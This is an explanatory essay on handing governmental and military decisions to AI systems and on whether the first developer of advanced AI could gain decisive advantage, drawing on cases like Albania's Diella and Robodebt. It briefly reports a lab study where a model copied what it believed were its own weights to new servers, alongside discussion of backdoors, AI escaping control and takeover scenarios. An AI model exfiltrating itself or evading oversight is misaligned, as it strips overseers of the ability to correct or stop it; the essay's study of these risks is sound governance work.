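# Giving AI systems power over human affairs, and the claim that the first to build advanced AI gains a decisive advantage

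## The two questions and the ideas they rest on

Research on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) deals with two questions that people often discuss separately. One is whether advanced AI systems should hold authority over decisions that govern people, such as who receives a state benefit or when an army fires. The other is whether the first company or state to build a sufficiently advanced system could use it to dominate everyone else. Competition connects the two questions, because requiring people to approve every step slows a competitor down and so gives it a reason to let its AI system decide. Whoever wins the race then keeps the advantage only if the system follows instructions.

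In an invented example, the staff of a defence ministry believe a rival country is six months ahead in AI. Their own AI system proposes experiments for the ministry's laboratories, writes software for its own successor and drafts plans for moving troops and aircraft. At first an officer must approve each proposal, but the system produces 400 a day and the officers can read only 40. The staff suspect that their rival has no such backlog. They stop requiring approval for experiments, then for software and, after a tense month on the border, for parts of the defence plan. Nobody in the ministry ever decides that a machine should run the country's defence. The staff drop the approvals because they think the rival will not wait, and they could do so without believing that the system has better judgement than the officers.

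*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2026), written by staff at the campaign group ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture, describes this mechanism. It reports that people who fear humanity will lose control of AI commonly expect organisations to hand over authority to AI systems as the systems become more effective, especially in military settings, where commanders worry about less hesitant competitors.

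Now suppose the ministry wins its race. It owns the strongest AI system in the world, and that system runs its laboratories and a good part of its army. If the officers can no longer make the system do what they want, then the system has won, not the ministry.

### What the basic terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people, though definitions vary. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) require it to match the most competent humans, while Amadori and colleagues speak of systems that can automate most of the tasks people perform. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 experts gave AI an even chance of outperforming people on nearly all tasks by 2047. Many researchers now expect AGI within a decade, and a few hold that it has already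 arrived. Some of the disagreement about dates probably comes from the different definitions. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly every cognitive field. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above us as we are above fieldmice.

A system that writes software for its own successor, like the ministry's, is no longer far-fetched. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents, which write and run programs by themselves, already play a crucial role in AI engineering, and they describe this as arguably the early stages of AI improving AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported in February that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. The length of task that agents can manage alone had doubled every seven months on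 average since 2019, so a figure from February soon understates what systems can do. The report also cites a laboratory study in which a model, given the opportunity, took what the researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and copied them to new servers.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend. Developers train these systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and training can go wrong in ways that stay hidden until circumstances change. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Bengio and colleagues also note that alignment can refer to the intentions of developers, users, a particular community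 or society as a whole, depending on context. A system that does exactly what its owner intends could still harm everyone else.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases with no clear way to regain control. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting such events from public information, quotes a more practical test from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Under that test, control is lost when the operator can neither prevent unwanted outcomes nor return the system to an earlier safe state. The term is used loosely, and the same paper acknowledges that a chatbot that gets round one of its guardrails is technically a case too.

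Researchers also distinguish active from passive loss of control. In the active form, a system circumvents or opposes human oversight. In the passive form, as *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) explains, people delegate important decisions to AI systems because they face competitive pressure and trust the systems' decisions. The imagined ministry is well on the way to the passive form. Its system has disobeyed no one, but the ministry is unwilling to do what taking the decisions back would require.

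In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that most writers on the subject never say what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control comes in degrees, and it depends on who holds it and at what level. A minister, for example, might lose control over procurement but keep it over war and peace. People can also lose control in this sense because of AI far below superintelligence. The definition is broad, and Chin and colleagues themselves say that the potential for such losses has existed for a long time. The narrower sense is more useful for questions about authority and dominance, but the point about degrees also applies to delegation.

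### Four degrees of delegation

Delegation means giving an AI system the authority to make a decision, or letting its output settle the decision in practice. It has four degrees, which the table illustrates with an order to move a squadron of drones to a forward base.

| Degree | What the system does | The drone order | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommends an action | A general reads the recommendation and writes the order | Nothing happens |
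| Approval | Acts after a person approves | The order is ready and the general signs it | Nothing happens |
| Override | Acts unless a person overrides it | The drones leave in ten minutes unless the general cancels | The drones leave |
| No override | Acts, and no person can override it | The drones leave and the general learns of it afterwards | The drones leave |

Under approval, which engineers and lawyers call having a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. The large step is from approval to override, where a decision takes effect unless someone stops it. A tired or absent general who would only delay an order under approval lets it through under override. Organisations with too few reviewers will be the first to be tempted by this step, because it clears the queue without formally taking away anyone's power.

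The degree of power a system has on paper may differ from the degree it has in practice. If an officer must approve the system's orders but signs 400 in a shift without reading them, the system in effect makes the decisions. An override is useful only to the extent that people have the time and information to use it. A general with the right to cancel a drone launch can't do so if the drones leave within a second. The degree of power also depends on the decision, so the same system may only advise on war plans but order spare parts with no override.

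### From Good's machine to decisive strategic advantage

The first-mover idea grew out of an argument that did not involve rival developers. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War, set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could design better ones still. Good called the rapid progress that would result from AI improving AI an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

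People often quote Good's sentence without the proviso, as the collection of his remarks on the website organism.earth does. In the same collection, Good says it is more likely than not that someone will build the machine within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but people still make the argument.

Good's passage describes machines overtaking people but doesn't discuss one country's machine overtaking another's. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, traces how the first idea led to the second. The science fiction author Vernor Vinge popularised Good's idea in the 1990s. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, began warning about superintelligence in 2001 and held that self-improvement might carry a system far past human level in days or even hours. Such speed would matter to rival projects because the first to start may finish before the next has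 begun.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's short paper *What is a Singleton?* (2005, printed in a journal in 2006) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine and even a moral code that spreads because its followers favour one another, so a singleton need not be a tyranny or a machine.

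All of these could solve coordination problems for the whole world, such as arms races. Any of them could also go bad. When a single state goes bad, others can overtake it, intervene or take in its emigrants, but a singleton would leave no outside power to do so. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. One route he named was a decisive lead in AI or in molecular nanotechnology (manufacturing at the scale of molecules), which the leader could use to keep everyone else from catching up.

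Bostrom gave that lead its current name, "decisive strategic advantage", in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An actor has one if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from this definition. In *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, Katja Grace (2014) separates two of Bostrom's questions: whether one project will gain such an advantage, and whether it will then use it to form a singleton.

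Pimpale counts an advantage as decisive only if the holder has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop all others from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. For example, a germ that killed 99 per cent of humanity would be useless to a democracy, though it might suit a terrorist group. This definition is easier to apply to particular weapons than Bostrom's. But a government's will is much harder to judge in advance than a weapon's effects, and Bostrom's definition usefully keeps those two uncertainties separate.

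### Ordinary and decisive advantages

A lead is how far one developer or country is ahead, usually measured in months. A first-mover advantage is any benefit from being first, whether it fades or lasts. A company that releases a product first may win customers and attract the best engineers, and an army that fields a new weapon first may have an advantage for a few years before others copy it. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissenting note to Grace's summary, argues that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or through a coalition in wartime, partly because an inventor earns more by selling widely than by keeping the technology to itself. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everybody else. He thinks a tenfold rise would make the team very rich but would not change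 the world order.

*The Free World Must Prevail* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), part of an essay series widely read in American technology and government circles, argues that superintelligence differs from other military technologies. A country that falls behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles can make up for it elsewhere, but Aschenbrenner says those who have superintelligence will have "complete dominance over those who don't".

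So the size of a lead does not by itself show which kind of advantage it is. A twelve-month lead might matter little if rivals can copy the work, but a great deal if an intelligence explosion happens in that time. Nuclear weapons make a decisive advantage harder to gain. As Pimpale points out, a holder whose opponent can still retaliate is deterred just as nuclear powers are now. To be decisive, the advantage would have to either defeat the opponent's secure second strike (its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack) or make the retaliation bearable.

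### Who could hold a decisive advantage

A state, alone or with allies, could hold the advantage, and so could a company, so statements that "America" or "China" will win AI leave out several candidates. Forethought, a research organisation, considers a company less likely than a country to outgrow the world economy, but still finds that outcome "strikingly plausible". Christiano doubts that a firm would get far, since a government would be more likely to confiscate an economically dominant company's assets than to let it take over.

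The holder could also be a small group inside a state or a company. Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials. In Forethought's scenario, a group that seized power could use obedient AI systems to automate the government and much of the economy, and so would depend on far fewer people. Amadori and colleagues mention an easier route, in which an engineer might plant a backdoor, a hidden means of commanding the system. For this reason Grace distinguishes the people who work on an AI project from the people who control it, who may be far fewer. She also describes a case with no holder, in which the developer sells copies of a very capable system to many customers and each copy works for the customer who bought it.

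The last candidate is the AI system itself. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage could turn international relations from anarchy into hierarchy, but that a superintelligence might end up at the top of that hierarchy instead if it escaped human control. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom thinks a superintelligence with a decisive advantage is more likely than a human group with one to use it to form a singleton.

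Amadori and colleagues locate a central disagreement among experts here. Adherents of what they call the dominance doctrine expect the first actor with superintelligence to gain overwhelming superiority. Adherents of the extinction doctrine largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but expect humanity to lose control of it. A third camp, the replacement doctrine, expects AI to take over much human work without overturning the economy or the balance of power. The first two camps differ mainly over whether the operators of a superintelligence could keep it aligned. A government that races for dominance is therefore betting that it can keep the system aligned as well as build it first. If alignment fails, a ministry that has given up its overrides along the way has fewer means of correcting the system.

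## How decisions pass from people to AI systems

The officers in the invented defence ministry gave up their approvals one at a time because they feared a faster rival. Competition is one of several ways that decisions pass to a machine. A government can grant a system authority openly. Officials can keep the right to approve decisions but stop seriously reviewing what they approve. An organisation can rely on a system for so long that nobody left on the staff can do the work. These routes overlap, but human control fails at a different point in each.

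| Route | What goes in | What comes out | Where control fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal grant | A law, decree or appointment | A system with official authority | Power goes to whoever runs the system |
| Approval without scrutiny | Recommendations, and a person who must sign them | Decisions under a person's name | The person lacks the time, motive or feedback to catch errors |
| Competition | Rivals, and a task that people slow down | Fewer approvals at every rival | Nobody can afford to restore them alone |
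| Dependence | Years of leaving the work to the system | Staff who can no longer do it | Taking the work back costs too much |

### A formal grant: Albania's AI minister

Albania has come closest to openly handing government decisions to an AI system. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented a cabinet that included Diella, an AI avatar, as minister for public procurement (government purchasing). Diella had begun that January as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online portal. Albanian procurement has a long record of corruption, and Rama promised tenders that would be "100% incorruptible". He told party delegates that decisions on tenders would leave the ministries and pass "into the hands of Diella", according to IntelliNews' *Albania names world's first AI-generated minister*.

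DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that the presidential decree of 15 September only made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". It did not list Diella among the ministers. Albania's constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person, so Diella could not lawfully have held the post. Three days after the decree, the government played the avatar's first speech to parliament, in which it said it was "not here to replace people, but to help them", as Semini reported in *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (2025).

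Diella does not appear to have decided any tenders since then. In October 2025, DW found no evidence that it had a real decision-making role. Four months later, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) still described it as a chatbot working within fixed limits. (The court case concerned an actor who says the government used her face and voice for the minister without her consent.) In October 2026, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said that procurement staff would start using AI that autumn (Abc News, *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*, 2026).

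On 17 November Rama introduced a new model of centralised procurement. The public broadcaster headlined a report by Kalemi (2026) *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, crediting "Minister Diella" with the presentation. But in his speech, which the government published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said that technology would support every step and people would still make the decisions. He said Diella was still "being prepared" to help with technical specifications, price limits and the evaluation of bids, and that work on the new electronic system was only about to start.

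Fourteen months after the appointment, Diella can at most advise, and perhaps not even that on tenders. *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member*, by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, describes a plan in which a human procurement expert would review Diella's recommendations at each stage before they became official. If that description is correct, even the plan never went beyond the degree called approval.

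The case still shows who gains when a government grants authority to software. The decree put Diella under the prime minister. Verfassungsblog's *Accession by Algorithm* (2026) points out that no parliamentary committee is responsible for the system and no real mechanism exists to oversee it. If Diella did start to score bids, power over tenders would move from many ministries to the few people who write its instructions and choose its data, and those people can take bribes. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group, although Diella's own development was not among the suspect contracts.

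### Approval without scrutiny

Governments more often have the system recommend a decision and an official sign it. This protects people only if the official really checks the recommendation.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. Bengio and colleagues attribute it partly to the human preference for mental shortcuts. They cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed annotations suggested by an AI system. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. An office can easily create the same extra effort, for example by requiring officials to give a written reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one.

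*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on whether people learn which AI systems deserve their trust. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The first experiment had 123 students, who learned the correct answer after each conversation. Participants in the second experiment did not get this feedback.

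With feedback, people came to trust the always-right assistant 67 per cent of the time and the always-wrong one 21 per cent. Without feedback, they could not tell the two apart, and the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, against 38 per cent for the always-right one. Trust also started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. The questions were hard (students in an earlier trial got 47 per cent right, slightly worse than guessing), so it was reasonable for participants to be open to persuasion. But officials often work without feedback too. A caseworker who wrongly turns down a claim learns of the mistake only if the claimant appeals and wins.

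Other research suggests that automation bias is less universal. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public on a task of identifying objects with AI help. Both groups showed automation bias at a rate of 9 per cent or lower, and more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. A review of earlier work, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who were paid by the task and had no stake in the outcome. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work that resembled their own jobs.

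This doesn't reassure me much about the officer who signs 400 orders in a shift. That officer may be an expert but, like the online worker, has a long queue and little reward for finding an error. The experiments suggest that reviewers can do the job if they have time, knowledge and a reason to care, but not that a law requiring review will give them these things.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) of the University of Michigan collected 41 documents from around the world, 23 of them laws or bills, that told public bodies how people should oversee algorithms. Green found two flaws. First, the policies assume that people can reliably catch an algorithm's errors, but most of the research suggests they can't. Second, the policies make algorithms look safe, which helps agencies adopt tools they should have rejected. When something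 goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the clerk who approved the decision.

Green would move the scrutiny earlier. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, and show evidence that its proposed form of human review works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the system. This requires much more than a signature and would slow adoption considerably, which Green seems to find acceptable. The proposal also assumes that the system stays roughly the same after approval, which was reasonable for the scoring tools of 2021 but is harder to assume for AI models that their developers replace every few months.

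### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's welfare agency used an automated scheme, soon known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. Robodebt is the best-documented failure of automated government decisions, though it involved no AI in the modern sense. A royal commission (a public inquiry with power to compel evidence) reported on it in July 2023.

Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office usually held only a total for the year. The benefits agency's computers compared that total with the income the person had declared. If the person failed to explain a mismatch, the system divided the annual figure evenly across 26 fortnights and treated the result as the person's actual fortnightly income.

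A hypothetical student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, A$26,000 in all, then loses the job and claims benefits for the second half, truthfully declaring no income in those 13 fortnights. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight of the year, so the system counts A$13,000 as undeclared income in the months on benefits and calculates a debt. The arithmetic is correct, but the rule fails for anyone whose earnings go up and down, as they tend to for people who move on and off benefits.

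Before Robodebt, officers investigated mismatches by hand, often by writing to employers, and handled about 20,000 cases a year. Under Robodebt the agency sent up to 20,000 notices a week and expected recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier and from employers that had since closed. Of the four degrees of delegation, this was the one in which a decision takes effect unless someone overrides it, and the agency left it to the debtor to get the decision overridden.

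People could ask for an internal review and then go to a tribunal, and some won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled repeatedly that averaging did not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and because rulings at that level were not published, each one helped a single person and left the rule in place. In November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, the government finally conceded that it had no legal basis for a debt calculated this way.

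By then the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. It repaid the money, settled a class action for A$112 million and in 2025 agreed to pay another A$475 million. Two mothers told the royal commission about sons who had killed themselves while the agency was pursuing them for debts. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She also found that government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that averaging would be unlawful.

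Robodebt is weak evidence about how often AI makes mistakes, because the system did not learn or exercise judgement. A better one might have detected that the student's income stopped halfway through the year. The system also did not take power from the officials, who chose the rule and kept using it despite warnings. A modern system could be worse in one respect. Carney could read the averaging rule and see its flaw, but nobody can read a large model's learned weights in that way.

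The institutional part of the case applies better to AI systems. Automation let the agency make many more decisions without adding people to check them. The same mistake reached hundreds of thousands of people before anyone with the power to stop it did so, and appeals dealt with it one case at a time. A more accurate system would make fewer errors, but they would still tend to fall on the same kinds of people, and an agency that expects savings would still have a reason not to look for errors.

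### Competition

Unlike companies and armies, the Australian welfare agency and the Albanian procurement office have no competitors. That may be part of why Rama can announce that decisions will remain human.

Suppose two firms use AI systems to set prices and order stock, and each has a manager approve every order. One firm drops the approvals for small orders and reacts to the market within minutes instead of a day. It wins customers, so the other firm does the same. The first firm loses its advantage, but whichever firm brought the approvals back would fall behind. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect this pressure to grow as AI systems become better than people at investment and supply decisions, and firms that insist on strict oversight may become uncompetitive. They expect states that rely on people for defence, economic planning or regulation to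 face the same pressure.

This mechanism depends on conditions that people who describe it often leave out. Human review must be what slows the process down, so skipping it saves little if the goods take three weeks to arrive anyway. The organisation must also suffer little from its errors, either because they are minor or because they harm someone else. An airline that skipped safety checks could turn its planes round faster, but it would lose that gain once a plane crashed. Where customers, insurers or courts punish mistakes heavily, careful review can be a competitive advantage. The pressure should therefore be strongest where speed brings immediate benefits and harm appears late or falls on outsiders.

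Software development meets these conditions fairly well, because programmers can test code and undo most changes, and it is where agents have advanced furthest. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published usage data on its coding agent in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* in February 2026. New users let the agent run without asking permission for each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40 per cent. The agent's longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

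Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns against 5 per cent for new users. They had moved from approving each step to watching the agent and overriding it. This may well be sensible for someone at a screen with a program that can be restored. Anthropic estimated that fewer than 1 per cent of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible. The figures describe one company's products in early 2026, and agents can now manage much longer tasks.

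Attackers have less reason to hesitate before delegating decisions to AI. *Delegation Without Living Governance* (Rohde, 2026) describes cyber operations from 2025 in which people chose the targets and approved each escalation, while AI agents decided how to probe the defences, which weaknesses to exploit and when to continue. Rohde anonymises the case and uses it as an illustration, so it is weak evidence. But it shows how a person can approve every major step and still not know what the system is doing in between.

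There is less evidence about governments, and it points to slower change. Albania's government was unusually eager to hand tenders to an AI system, but after more than a year it was promising that people would make the decisions. The law and the difficulty of connecting a new system to dozens of old public registers both contributed to the delay.

### Dependence

An organisation can in principle take back a task it has delegated to an AI system, but in practice it may no longer have people who can do the work.

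People's ability to do a task tends to start declining before an AI system can do it well. Once people expect AI to take over the task, firms stop training staff for it and students stop learning it, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. The resulting shortage of skilled people is another reason to automate. Next, the remaining staff get less practice, and the organisation redesigns its forms, deadlines and budgets around the system's speed. An office that processes 20,000 cases a week with 50 people can't go back to doing them by hand, even if all 50 remember how. At that point people still have the right to switch the system off, but doing so would, for example, stop benefit payments or ground aircraft.

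*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides some early evidence on the loss of skill. It covers four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In examinations carried out without the AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the clinics adopted it, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The study was not randomised, and differences between the patients might explain some of the drop. Still, the doctors were experienced specialists, and the drop appeared within months.

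Skills come back with practice, and some organisations deliberately protect them. Airlines make pilots fly by hand in simulators, although the autopilot does most of the real flying. This training costs money every year and has no visible benefit until the automation fails, so an organisation under competitive pressure will be tempted to cut the training.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues extend the idea of dependence from single organisations to whole societies. They argue that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system rebels and AI capabilities never jump suddenly.

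They first ask why these institutions serve people at all. Part of the answer is deliberate control, such as voting, boycotts and strikes, but they think the larger part is that institutions need people. Wages make up about 60 per cent of the American economy, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. Firms make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because firms need their work.

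States also need people. Citizens pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, and governments' need for them has pushed governments to provide schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator depends on police and soldiers, who may refuse an order to shoot. This need is weaker in rentier states, which live on oil or similar income instead of taxes. Kulveit and colleagues point out that these states can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and give less attention to everyone else.

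One argument is that if AI systems do most of the work, all states could come to resemble rentier states, with tax revenue coming from the profits of AI companies. AI systems would draft the laws, run the offices and guard the borders. Elections might continue, but the government would lose little by ignoring them. In the milder version, people live well but have no say over where society is heading. In the severe version, they can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

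The obvious remedy of taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would leave citizens dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that aligning individual AI systems would not be enough. Every system might do just what its owner asks, while competition pushes the owners toward a collective outcome that none of them wanted.

Critics have disputed the claim that people would let this happen. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that gradual scenarios leave out feedback that corrects problems and include only feedback that makes them worse. People react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened, as depositors do when a rumour starts a bank run, so they would organise, strike, vote and perhaps riot long before AI had made them irrelevant. Countries would also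 adopt AI at different speeds and in different ways. Jedlička therefore expects reversals and sharp breaks rather than a smooth decline, and thinks the conflict over AI's arrival might do more damage than the technology.

Kulveit and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They argue that pressure in one area weakens resistance in the others, since companies that profit from AI can spend the profits on lobbying and influencing public opinion. They add that a government with AI surveillance and AI police could stop a protest movement before it grew. Jedlička's point is still persuasive for the early years, when workers can strike and soldiers can disobey, but Kulveit and colleagues are more persuasive about what happens if those years pass without effective resistance.

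The premise about states is also open to doubt. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, who neither work nor fight. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over many decades and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Evidently institutions and habits matter as well as need. A defender of the premise could answer that pensioners have working children who vote, and that even Norway still needs teachers, soldiers and taxpayers. No state has ever been able to function with only a small fraction of its people, so history can't settle what such a state would do.

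Another objection is that AI could strengthen citizens too. An assistant that reads every tender and draft law on a voter's behalf would make it harder for officials to hide what they are doing. This seems right, and it is a reason to care who controls the assistants, but such assistants would not restore the leverage that people have when they can refuse to work.

As a forecast, gradual disempowerment depends on many assumptions, above all that AI will replace human labour almost completely rather than just change it. It is more persuasive as an account of what people would lose if that happened. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the process with measures such as AI's share of national income and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. People could then see it happening while they still have the leverage to act.

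## Arguments for and against giving AI systems authority

Competition and dependence can lead people to hand decisions to AI systems even if no one has concluded that the systems decide better than people. Some researchers think AI systems do make certain decisions better, and that keeping people in charge of those decisions does harm.

### The case for delegation

People decide less consistently than they think. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, describes asylum judges who reach very different results even though they receive their cases at random. American trademark judges claim to weigh up to thirteen factors when deciding whether consumers would confuse two brands, but appear to use only two.

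Bail decisions are a fair test of accuracy because the judge has to predict something that either happens or doesn't. Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether to release the defendant before trial. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who used cases in which judges could legally consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. The study couldn't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. But because the courts had assigned cases at random, the researchers could use the behavior of defendants released by lenient judges to estimate how similar defendants jailed by strict judges would have behaved.

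In the simulation, their model could have cut crime (mostly failures to appear in court) by up to 24.7 per cent while jailing as many people as before, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. Racial disparities fell as well. The judges had released defendants with a 75 per cent risk nearly as often as those with a 48 per cent risk. Even a model trained only to imitate the judges did better than they did, presumably because it learned their usual practice without their lapses. If these figures are roughly right, leaving bail to judges harms people who are jailed although they would have turned up for trial, and people who are harmed by defendants whom a better forecast would have kept in jail.

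*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) compared the consistency of the AI model GPT-5 with that of 61 American federal judges, using a case the judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A woman suffers US$750,000 worth of pain and disfigurement in a car accident, and the court must choose between the law of Kansas, which caps such damages at US$250,000, and the law of Nebraska, which does not. Some versions of the case required the court to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. Others required the law of the state with the closest connection to the case, which the experimenters took to be the one where both parties lived. The judges followed the law 52 per cent of the time, while GPT-5 followed it in all 200 runs.

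Posner and Saran had found something similar with an older model. In *Judge AI* (2026), GPT-4o decided a war crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had also decided. The judges tended to favour a defendant who showed regret over one who mocked the court, although the defendant's attitude was legally irrelevant. GPT-4o ignored it and followed precedent, much as law students had.

This does not necessarily make AI a better judge. In the accident case, the judges applied the cap 31 per cent of the time, though the law called for it 46 per cent of the time. Posner and Saran suspect that many of them thought it unjust to take two-thirds of the money from a badly injured woman. A long tradition in legal thought holds that judges keep the law tolerable by departing from it in such cases. The test of the closest connection also leaves room for discretion, so some of the judges' "errors" may be defensible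 readings of the law.

AI systems are also fast, and slow decisions do harm. *Artificial Intelligence in emergency department triage*, a 2026 review, found that AI consistently beat standard protocols at identifying the patients in most danger, though most of the studies were each done at a single hospital. Software can also compare millions of financial records, which an understaffed tax office can't do by hand.

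Software also has no debts, relatives or career that could corrupt its decisions, and Albania's prime minister promised corruption-free tenders on that basis. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky suggests that majorities dislike automated profiling partly because they can count on human officials to be biased in their favour.

Finally, AI might help rivals to cooperate. Suppose two states share a river and each fears that the other will take too much. If a system that both have inspected releases the water by an agreed formula, neither can cheat in a dry year, as long as each can check that the other is still running the system it inspected. Some experimental evidence supports the idea. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) found that people cooperated more when artificial agents played for them in a game where everyone stands to lose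 if the group contributes too little. But the paper also cites a survey of more than 90 experiments in which people tended to act more selfishly when computer players were present.

### A trial in real courtrooms

Simulations rest on assumptions about what would have happened. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, tested a risk score in 1,891 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. In about half of the hearings, chosen at random, the judge saw the score and a recommendation. Judges agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw it, but they made just as many mistakes. Following the score alone would have led to worse decisions than the judges made, largely because it recommended cash bail for people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. A large language model also did worse than the judges.

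This evidence is stronger than the bail simulation, but it concerns less capable systems. The Wisconsin score combines nine facts about a person's age and criminal record, and the language model is at least two years old. A later analysis of Kleinberg's data, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe, helps reconcile the two results. It estimated that at least a fifth of judges make systematic mistakes. Having the algorithm make the decisions where those mistakes occur worked better than leaving every decision to people. Whether it was better to have the algorithm decide every case depended on how one weighs the harm of jail against the harm of crime. So the evidence supports handing over particular kinds of decision after testing, but not much more.

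### One mistake in a thousand offices

Average accuracy also hides how errors fall. The following figures are invented for illustration.

Suppose 1,000 offices each decide one case. If people make the decisions and each errs independently 10 per cent of the time, the expected number of errors is 1,000 × 0.10 = 100, and the actual number will almost always lie between 70 and 130. If one AI system decides for all the offices and errs 2 per cent of the time, the expected number is only 1,000 × 0.02 = 20, but each error occurs in every office at once. Out of 100 rounds of decisions, about 98 would produce no errors and two would produce 1,000.

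| | 1,000 people | One shared AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error | 10 per cent each, independently | 2 per cent, in every office at once |
| Expected errors | 100 | 20 |
| Expected harm if errors simply add up | 100 | 20 |
| Expected harm if a total failure costs as much as 10,000 single errors | 100 | 200 |

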